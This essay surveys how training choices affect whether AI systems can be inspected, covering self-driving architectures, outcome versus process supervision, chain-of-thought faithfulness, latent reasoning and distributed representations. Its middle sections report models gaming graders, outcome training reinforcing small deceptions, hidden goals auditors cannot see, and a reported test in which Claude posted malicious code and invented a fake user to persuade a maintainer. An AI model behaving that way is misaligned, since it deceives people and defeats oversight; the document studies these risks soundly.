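Mobileye kept its modules but added more learning. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) contrasts "monolithic" systems with "compound" ones made of several components. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's design as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts, with at least one model each for sensing, planning and acting. In January 2026, Schwiger reported that the company was developing a slower layer for reasoning about context, separate from the fast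 decisions that keep the car safe (*Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

Wayve, a London company, has built its driving software around end-to-end learning since its early years. It also developed GAIA, which Xu and colleagues list among models that generate driving scenes, including rare conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described a hybrid design in December 2025. Training signals pass through the whole model, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which the company uses to check planned paths.

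Waymo's hybrid resembles what Xu and colleagues call "modular end-to-end" systems, such as the research designs MP3, UniAD and DiffStack. These systems train perception, prediction and planning under a shared objective but keep intermediate results that people can inspect. The cheque reader of the 1990s followed much the same principle.

Readable outputs can fully explain a car's decision only if the planner doesn't also use signals that nobody can read. In *DeepDriving*, the controller received only the 13 numbers and the car's speed, so these inputs accounted for everything it did. In a hybrid, the planner may also receive unreadable internal signals. A display can then show a pedestrian in the right place while the car acts on something else. The readable outputs are still useful for finding perception errors.

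### Enforcing rules

Checking a rule about following distance requires a measured distance, which a network that outputs only steering doesn't provide. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule requires a car to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the rules don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof covers only driving decisions, so a car that misjudges a distance can apply the rules correctly to that wrong distance and still crash.

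The rules don't depend on how engineers build the planner, which weakens the case against end-to-end training. A separate checker can measure distances and override a learned driving model. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer monitors an end-to-end model called TransFuser++ using outputs such as detected obstacles and estimated lanes. The model already produced these outputs, although nobody had designed it to work with other modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that practical end-to-end cars will probably need such run-time checks, and that engineers can add them without giving up end-to-end learning.

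### Evidence of safety

The 2017 Mobileye paper also estimated how far a car would have to drive to prove its safety by mileage alone. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, so a company would need about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, to show that a car is a thousand times safer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought any change to the planning software would restart the count, because the change might introduce a new fault. This applies to modular planners too, so the 1/ε problem isn't limited to end-to-end systems. A modular design avoids it only where engineers can justify assuming independence or prove a rule.

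The public evidence for end-to-end driving is still mostly benchmark scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that most published systems offer measured improvements but no formal guarantee. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods of approving cars one module at a time will reach their limits in fully autonomous driving, and proposes a hybrid that engineers could still interpret and debug.

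The strongest road data come from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent with the driverless cars, although there were few such crashes. The distance is less than 0.2% of the 30 billion miles in the Mobileye estimate, and Waymo changed its software during the period studied.

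Tesla's supervised system has no comparable figure, because a human driver can step in before a mistake becomes a crash. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven against traffic. Waymo's better record can't be credited to its modular design, because its cars also have laser sensors and radar and stay in areas the company has mapped.

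Waymo has also had trouble making its cars obey a simple rule. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after the company first tried to fix the problem.

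## Rewarding final answers instead of reasoning steps

A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If the score depends only on the final answer, training sets no target for the reasoning steps, just as it set none for the hidden unit in the two-weight network.

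Rewarding a model for its final answer is called outcome supervision. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each reasoning step. Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they decided whether to train a cheque reader's modules separately or together.

### One problem, two kinds of training

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on final answers. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12, but the reason it gave was that there are "2 days in a day", which is nonsense.

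Under outcome supervision, training on this problem goes as follows:

1. **Sampling:** The model writes many complete solutions, 96 in this study.
2. **Scoring:** A program compares each final answer with 12 and gives the solution a 1 or a 0.
3. **Reinforcement:** Training makes all the text in the successful solutions more likely, including the claim about two days in a day.

Under process supervision, the last two stages change:

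1. **Sampling:** The model writes complete solutions, or several candidates for the next step.
2. **Scoring:** A person marks each step, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict such marks) does so. The first step here is right and the second is wrong.
3. **Reinforcement:** Training makes the first step more likely but not the second.

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights after one solution is proportional to one of these sums over its steps:

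- **Outcome supervision:** R × Σ ∇ log p(step)
- **Process supervision:** Σ r × ∇ log p(step)

Here ∇ log p(step) is the direction to move the weights to make that step more likely, given the text before it. R is a single score for the whole solution, while r is a separate score for each step. With R = 1, training applies the full update to both steps of the mask solution.

Outcome supervision does discourage bad steps indirectly, because they usually lead to wrong answers. The mask solution still reached the right answer, probably because the model didn't use the bad sentence to get it. A model that consistently applied the rule it wrote would also answer 12 if the question asked about five days, when the right answer would be 30. More likely, the model multiplied by the number of days in the question and wrote a poor explanation.

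### The 2022 case for supervising steps

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued for process supervision in the essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. They were defending their own approach, since Ought was building a research assistant on this principle. They contrasted systems made of understandable steps, each supervised separately, with systems that developers optimise end to end for a final result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had launched many similar telescopes. By contrast, the designers of MuZero, a game-playing program, trained all its parts together to predict good moves. The part they called a dynamics network therefore need not contain anything a person would recognise as the rules of the game.

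Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers have no results to train on for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts that would take decades to score. They also saw a safety problem. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable substitute that doesn't fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that sufficiently capable systems would eventually game such measures, for example by tampering with sensors, wherever that was easier than doing the job.

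Uesato and colleagues describe a problem that step-by-step feedback could help prevent. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction might learn to shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, training doesn't reward an action for the preference shifts it causes later. The drawback is that the judges have to understand the task. A program can score a chip layout by its area and power use, but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge.

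Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that developers could almost always improve a chosen metric by training all of a system's components together, but the components would then lose their separate meanings. In vision and language, end-to-end systems had already outperformed structured ones on the standard benchmarks. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the other components' roles.

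Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, asked why anyone maintaining such a system would add that rule despite strong pressure to optimise for results. He thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, because a robot maker could combine general-purpose vision and action networks whose training costs were spread across many other products. Another commenter replied that maintainers have a selfish reason to care about the process, because a system trained only on results may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

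Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examined a different version of the idea, which he attributed to Holden Karnofsky. In this version, an AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Auditors judge some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each judgement changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agreed that this solves one problem with outcome training. If a model gets a better result by misleading someone in a small way and nobody notices, outcome training reinforces the deception, and the model may go on to deceive people more often and more skilfully. This cycle can't start in Karnofsky's version because it never rewards an action for its real-world consequences.

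Byrnes thought a harder problem remained. A model might acquire goals of its own during training and act on them only once its circumstances changed, and auditors who see its proposals don't see the thinking behind them. He also expected that requiring auditors to approve each step would make advanced systems much less capable. An auditor who hasn't followed a long aircraft design project can't tell whether asking a supplier about the tempering of its steel bolts is the best next step. Auditors would also seldom approve moves that people understand only afterwards, like move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo. Byrnes allowed that the requirement might not make the systems of the time less capable, and might even improve them, and said his view depended on how he expected future AI to work.

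### Experiments on mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of primary school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people check 200 solutions with correct answers from each of the main versions of the model for wrong steps. For each question, each version wrote 96 solutions and chose one, either from those giving the most common answer or with the help of a reward model.

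| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

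Training on final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating complete human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-written answer per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. The figures for wrong steps are rough, and the 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

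The reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the model that had never seen human solutions, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this might not carry over to other subjects. Bad steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics, but manipulating a user may well lead to a high rating.

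In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a stronger starting model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. The reward model multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, and scored the solution by the resulting probability that every step was correct. If it gave the two steps of the mask solution 0.98 and 0.05, the whole solution would score 0.049.

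Choosing the solution that this reward model scored highest out of many gave the correct answer to 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback differed, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. They wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

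In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues tested graders but never used them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues had done so on easier problems, where a reward model trained on steps did no better than one trained on outcomes (12.9% wrong answers against 12.7%).

### Why later models relied on results

Learning from results alone ought to take more data, because the learner has to work out which step went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the disadvantage is smaller than most researchers assumed. Their method starts with solutions that each have one total score. It finds a rule for scoring single steps whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, and then trains on the step scores. When the method estimates how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) will do, the error is at most on the order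 of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N).

H is the number of steps, N the number of scored solutions, M the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C is the largest factor by which any combination of a situation and a step taken in it is more frequent under the new policy than in the data.

The important part is C. Suppose a solution has 20 independent choices, and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of them. C is then 2, whereas the more obvious analysis, which compares the probabilities of whole solutions, gives a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Those factors can still matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which analyses a different setting, finds that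 process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20-step reasoning and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. It treats the two results as compatible.

The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the steps' true scores. A final-answer check gives the mask solution full marks, so the total from this check doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. A model that learns efficiently from such a check would produce right answers, but not necessarily sensible steps.

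Practical experience probably influenced developers more than theory did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of training a reasoning model. The first version, R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The second reward made the reasoning easy to find but didn't assess it. For these tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether for final answers or for reasoning steps, because a model under large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

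Other researchers have described the same weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit flaws in a step-by-step reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using such a model makes grading opaque and easy to game again, problems that automatic answer checks had removed. It proposes having a program check the steps instead, which requires the steps to have a formal structure. These objections are consistent with the success of Lightman and colleagues, since a grader that ranks finished solutions well can still fail once a model trains against it.

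R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding only results doesn't constrain the form of the reasoning. For the released model, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a reward for keeping to one language. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a final stage that also used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The language reward made the text somewhat more readable and, DeepSeek reported, reduced performance only slightly.

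### Christiano's warning

Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete check. Many mathematics and programming problems nearly meet that standard, but open-ended work on a computer usually doesn't.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores whole answers according to people's ratings. Stuhlmüller and Byun credited him and Jonathan Uesato with most of the new ideas in their essay. On 9 November 2026, he gave the first of three lectures in Toronto, *AI alignment: What's working and what's not*. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both worried that training teaches models to score highly instead of to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Wells (2026) quotes Christiano in *Driverless* as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover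 within the next 3 years".

Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude posted malicious code, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The incident fits his explanation but doesn't establish that rewarding results caused the behaviour. His forecast is a personal judgement. In an interview a week later, he thought better graders would help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

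### What a chain of thought reveals

Developers who reward only final answers can still read the model's reasoning steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain of calculations it can complete before writing something down. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, so the calculation depends partly on the text. Because the model learned from human writing, its words also have their ordinary meanings at first. But Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of the reasoning may still happen in the network's activations.

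A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests. Researchers ask for the answer without the reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after they insert a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. In another test, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning.

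Reasoning models often fail the hint test. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training on outcomes at first made a model more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its reasoning therefore showed most of the bad influences, but little of how it reached many of its right answers.

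Models do better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question with the two swapped. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of bias in 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning showed it in 0.04%.

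Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that the result changes with the classifier used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Simple hints may also be a poor test of the behaviour that worries developers, since a model can follow them with hardly any reasoning. Von Arx and Deng of METR reported in 2025 that when a model needed complicated reasoning to use a hint, that reasoning nearly always appeared in the text. An unfaithful chain of thought can therefore still be useful for monitoring. Optimisation pressure can make it less useful. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't assess the reasoning directly.

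### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A model can reason without using text. To write a token, it turns a vector, often thousands of numbers long, into a probability for each possible token, then picks a token and takes it as its next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method in which the model takes the vector itself as its next input for several steps before returning to text.

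The vector can hold more information than a token, and it doesn't have to commit the model to one line of reasoning. Backpropagation can run from the final answer back through all these steps because no token choice interrupts the calculation. In tests with the small model GPT-2, Coconut solved 97% of logic problems that required searching through many paths, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On primary school word problems, Coconut solved 34% and written reasoning solved 43%.

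A person can mark the written step "2 days in a day" as wrong, but can't do the same for a vector of several thousand numbers. The relabelling argument applies to these vectors too. Researchers can try to decode them after the fact, but they face the same difficulties as in interpreting any hidden layer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* warns that reasoning in vectors could widen the gap between what models compute and what they write.

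Developers considering hidden reasoning already have a readable alternative that performs well, which the engineers of 2012 did not. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, urged developers to consider how such design choices would affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

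## Spreading each concept over many units

A hidden vector is hard to read partly because its individual numbers need not stand for anything a person would recognise. Designers can avoid this with a local representation, in which one unit stands for one concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued against this scheme in the chapter *Distributed Representations*, but they first acknowledged its main attraction, which is that a local network is easy to understand because its structure "mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains".

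Hinton and colleagues preferred distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. They called this scheme harder to think about, and considered it worthwhile only if it was more efficient or had useful properties that a scheme with one unit per concept couldn't easily provide. So they already knew about the loss of readability in 1986, but they were mainly trying to explain how minds work and had no machine that someone would have to supervise.

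### Learning about gorillas from chimpanzees

One benefit was automatic generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a network represents a chimpanzee by activity in units A, B and C, and a gorilla by activity in A, B and D. To store the fact about chimpanzees, training strengthens the connections from A, B and C to the pattern for liking onions by one point each. The chimpanzee pattern now activates the onion pattern with three points of added strength, and the gorilla pattern activates it with two, although the network was not trained on gorillas.

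If the network later learns that gibbons (A, B and E) and orangutans (A, B and F) dislike onions, training weakens the connections from A and B. Liking onions then depends mainly on C, which is active only for chimpanzees. In a local network, the original fact about chimpanzees would have changed only the chimpanzee unit's connections. Designers who wanted it to affect gorillas would have had to add another process, such as spreading activity between the units for similar animals.

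The overlap also means that the network doesn't store the fact about chimpanzees in any one place. As in the two-weight network, a change meant for one case affects others. Hinton and colleagues noted that this is harmful when the items are unrelated, and researchers call the harmful effect interference.

A distributed network can also learn a new concept without a new unit, by slightly adjusting many existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable. A local network has to find a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, a given unit has a 1% chance of being connected to any particular other unit, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of being connected to six particular units. The chance that any unit in the network is connected to all six is therefore about one in a million. This argument is stronger for brains than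 for artificial networks, where engineers can add units and usually connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

### Coarse coding

The efficiency argument concerns how many units a network needs. Hinton and colleagues considered a network that must represent the position of a dot on a surface. They measured its accuracy by the number of different codes it produces as the dot moves a standard distance.

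A local scheme divides the surface into small zones that don't overlap and gives each zone its own unit. On a square surface, a thousand units make a grid of about 32 by 32, so a dot crossing the square produces about 32 different codes.

Coarse coding uses larger zones that overlap. Suppose the same thousand units have circular zones of radius 0.1, scattered at random. The dot activates every unit whose zone contains it, or about 31 units at a time. The accuracy follows from counting boundaries:

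- The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone.
- The dot passes through every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of its path. Those centres lie in a strip 0.2 wide, a fifth of the square, so there are about 200 of them.
- The dot enters and leaves each zone once, which gives about 400 changes of code.

In general, the number of zones on the path is proportional to the number of units, n, and to the width of the strip, which depends on the radius, r. If a feature takes k numbers to describe, the strip becomes a k-dimensional cylinder around the path. Its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as r^(k−1). This gives

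- **Coarse coding:** accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)
- **Local coding:** accuracy ∝ n^(1/k)

The chapter's example is a kind of edge in three-dimensional space that takes six numbers to describe. For such an edge, doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate without adding units. A local scheme would need 2⁶ = 64 times as many units to double its accuracy.

This efficiency makes the network harder for a person to read. In the local grid, one active unit locates the dot to within a thousandth of the square. With coarse coding, one active unit narrows the position only to a circle covering about 3% of the square, and finding the exact position requires knowing where all 31 circles overlap. A person could still state what each unit means, because its zone is a single region.

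Coarse coding works only if the features present at any one time are sparse. If several dots fall inside the same zones, more than one combination of positions could have activated the same units. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, making the zones about as wide as the gaps between features that are present together. In the example, the dots would have to be roughly 0.2 apart. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton describes this as gaining accuracy by giving up resolution.

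Coarse coding depends on sparse features because its gain comes from using units that would otherwise be idle. An on-or-off unit that is active half the time carries one bit of information, while one that is active 1% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. If a local scheme would already keep its units active about half the time, coarse coding can only do worse. Coarse coding also works only if nearby features call for similar responses, since they activate mostly the same units.

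### Shared units for unrelated words

Hinton and colleagues showed that a network can use shared units to turn written words into meanings, a task that seems to need one unit per word because spelling is usually a poor guide to meaning. In their design, each middle unit responds to a set of words with similar spellings, such as those that start with the same letters. It supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of those words. An element becomes active only if all the active middle units support it.

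Suppose each word activates u middle units, each middle unit responds to w words, and a fraction p of all words contain a given element of meaning. The chance that an element becomes active by mistake is

f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

If p is 1%, u is 100 and w is 200, there are twice as many words as middle units, and f is only about 5 in 10 million. If w rises to 400, f jumps to 16%. Sharing units causes almost no errors up to a point, but then quickly becomes unreliable.

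These middle units are harder to interpret than the zones on the square, because the words that activate one of them may have nothing in common except some letters. Researchers would now call such a unit a polysemantic neuron.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network on 20 words, and it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed a middle unit, the network usually became slightly less reliable on several words but did not lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it gave the exact meaning of another word. They compared these errors to those of patients with a reading disorder who see "peach" and say "apricot". The network is robust, but an engineer looking for faults would see many wrong answers that look just like right ones.

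In another test, they damaged the connections with random noise and retrained the network on most of the words. Its performance on the words they left out improved substantially too. This helps someone repairing a network, but it would be a drawback for someone who had removed a piece of knowledge on purpose, because further training on other things could bring it back.

### What the 1986 chapter kept separate

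In the chapter, Hinton and colleagues expected different modules to handle completely different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with patterns distributed inside each module rather than over the whole network. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". To store the fact about onions, for example, one module holds the animal that does the liking and another holds the thing it likes. An observer might not be able to read the pattern in either module, but would know what kind of thing it represented.

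Most later networks lack these module boundaries, and end-to-end training doesn't create them. Some of the difficulty in understanding and controlling today's systems may therefore come from combining end-to-end training with distributed representations.

They also used separate roles as part of their answer to a problem about structure. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are built from parts, which is why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They held that a network either lacks this structure or merely implements a conventional symbolic system. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, Chalmers replied that they had underestimated the difference between local and distributed representations.

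Hinton and colleagues gave another reason not to overrate local networks. They warned that someone who has set all the connections by hand can more easily believe they understand the network, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on many units influencing one another. Knowing what each unit stands for isn't enough to predict what thousands of them will do together.

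### The case for local codes

The best-developed alternative at the time came from the University of Rochester, where Feldman and Ballard set out a general model in 1982 for networks of simple units working in parallel. Goldsmith (1998) cites it as an example of a local approach in which the parts of a model correspond fairly transparently to the theory behind it.

*Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) gives an example of this transparency, a network designed by Lokendra Shastri in which a person can follow every step. One unit stands for ham, another for having a taste and a third for saltiness. An intermediate unit connects to all three and becomes active when any two of them are. If someone activates "ham" and "has taste", the intermediate unit turns on and activates "salty". The network can also work in the other direction and identify a salty, pink food as ham.

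Feldman argued that sharing units caused confusion, because two concepts presented together would produce a garbled mixture of their patterns. Citing earlier calculations, he said that a memory of a million units would work reliably only if each concept activated about 20 of them. He also pointed out that linking two concepts through a single intermediate unit would take far fewer connections than linking every unit in two large patterns.

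Feldman, however, proposed that between 3 and 100 units represent each concept, with some overlap, rather than one neuron per concept. If each combination of values had its own neuron, a visual system that distinguished ten values of six properties at a million points would need 10¹² neurons, ten times as many as the brain has. He even used a version of coarse coding, which cut the units needed at each point from a million to 1,920. Feldman thought that the remaining disagreement was largely about research strategy, and that many scientists disliked explicit networks because such networks seemed to reveal little about intelligence in general or how it develops. He also conceded that a network of single-concept units can behave in unexpected ways, as people who repair electronic circuits know.

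By 2000, distributed models dominated this part of psychology. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*, argued that researchers had underestimated local models. By his definition, a local model of word recognition has, for each familiar word, at least one unit that responds most strongly to that word. It can still use distributed representations elsewhere. Cook (2000), in *Localist representations and theoretical clarity*, thought the most important advantage of local models was clarity, because distributed representations are "normally closed to theoretical interpretation".

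Bowers added evidence from brains in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), citing recordings of very selective neurons. One neuron, in a monkey, responded strongly to only one of 27 faces. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that this was one neuron out of 850, and that it might have responded to other faces if the researchers had shown the monkey more of them. They cited an estimate that each neuron in a memory region of the human brain may respond to 50–150 different objects.

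Recordings that seem to favour distributed codes are also hard to interpret. Researchers recorded 14 face-sensitive neurons in monkeys and concluded that the code was distributed, because the number of faces they could distinguish from the neurons' activity grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, Page (2017) reproduced this pattern with a simulated local network. A unit that represents someone's great-aunt also responds somewhat to a similar-looking grandmother, so it carries information about faces it doesn't represent. Measuring activity on a limited set of inputs may therefore not be enough to tell which kind of code a network uses.

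### When ordinary networks learn local codes

In an artificial network, researchers can test every unit on every input. Gale, Martin and Bowers did this in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), using small networks that sorted strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as local if its activity for one class never overlapped with its activity for any other class. Nobody had trained the units to be local, but usually up to 10% of them were.

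The number of local units depended on details that engineers normally choose for other reasons:

- **Shared features:** Local units appeared only when members of a class had enough in common. They vanished when random changes removed about 40% of each class's shared block of ones.
- **Output format:** Giving each class its own output unit, as most image classifiers do, left very few local units in the hidden layer.
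- **Dropout:** This technique disconnects a random share of the units during training. The average number of local units was 18 without dropout, 21 with 50% dropout and 74 with 90%.

The effect was small at the dropout rates engineers typically use, 20–50%. Even without dropout, networks trained the same way had 8 to 34 local units. All the networks classified their training examples perfectly, so the extra local units did not reduce accuracy on this simple task. Gale and colleagues did not show that such units would appear as often in large networks, and a unit can be selective without the rest of the network depending on it.

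An earlier study by Bowers and colleagues found a different reason for networks to learn local codes. According to Medical Xpress (2014), networks can learn highly selective units when they have to keep several words in memory at once. Units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY can all be active together without ambiguity, whereas three overlapping patterns may blend. This agrees with the 1986 sparsity condition, since shared units work badly when many things are present at once.

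### Choosing a code or letting training find one

Supporters of distributed representations accepted that local units sometimes appear. Plaut and McClelland argued in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000), a reply to Page, that researchers should let the task determine the representation. Training tends to produce dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in pronouncing English words, and much sparser ones when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in naming faces.

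Plaut and McClelland also found practical problems with local learning. Local models could generalise, but only because their inputs were already distributed patterns, with similar patterns for similar things. Page had not explained how a network would learn those patterns. The designer also had to decide how different an input must be before it gets a new unit. Plaut and McClelland asked, for example, whether a reader who sees the misspelling "ANTARTICA" needs a separate unit for it. In their experience, this threshold needed careful tuning for each set of training data.

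In their 2010 paper, Plaut and McClelland extended the objection to everyday objects. A person can recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so the unit would have to stand for toast in general. But toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings, and any fixed set of units will miss some distinction that matters on some occasion. Bowers partly answers this in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, where he says the theory was only ever about familiar items. That still leaves open how finely to divide a familiar category.

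Plaut and McClelland doubted that a brain benefits from having units that correspond to meaningful things, or that are convenient for the people modelling it. This is reasonable for brains, which did not evolve to be inspected. It applies less to engineers, who may accept a less efficient representation if it lets them check and correct a machine.

Engineers in 2000 could not choose local codes and keep the rest of their design unchanged. Page acknowledged that backpropagation doesn't naturally produce local units at the levels that matter. Networks trained with it therefore used mostly distributed codes unless designers added something to prevent this. Researchers built language models around local representations only much later.

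A distributed code can still contain features that people recognise. Plaut and McClelland describe a network that Hinton trained in 1986 to learn the relationships in two families. In some runs, individual units represented a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. More often, these properties corresponded to the main directions in which the patterns across many units varied. To interpret such a network, a person first has to find those directions. This is harder with superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

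## Why shared units are hard to read and hard to edit

Some units in ordinary networks are easy to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons (another name for units) that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Other neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. In 2017, Olah and colleagues showed one that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says this example helped to popularise the problem. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a neuron in the image network ResNet50 that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars.

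These neurons are polysemantic, like the units that served unrelated words in the 1986 network. Someone who sees the ResNet50 neuron switch on can't tell whether the picture shows lipstick or a boar. Disabling it to make the network ignore lipstick may also make the network worse at recognising boars.

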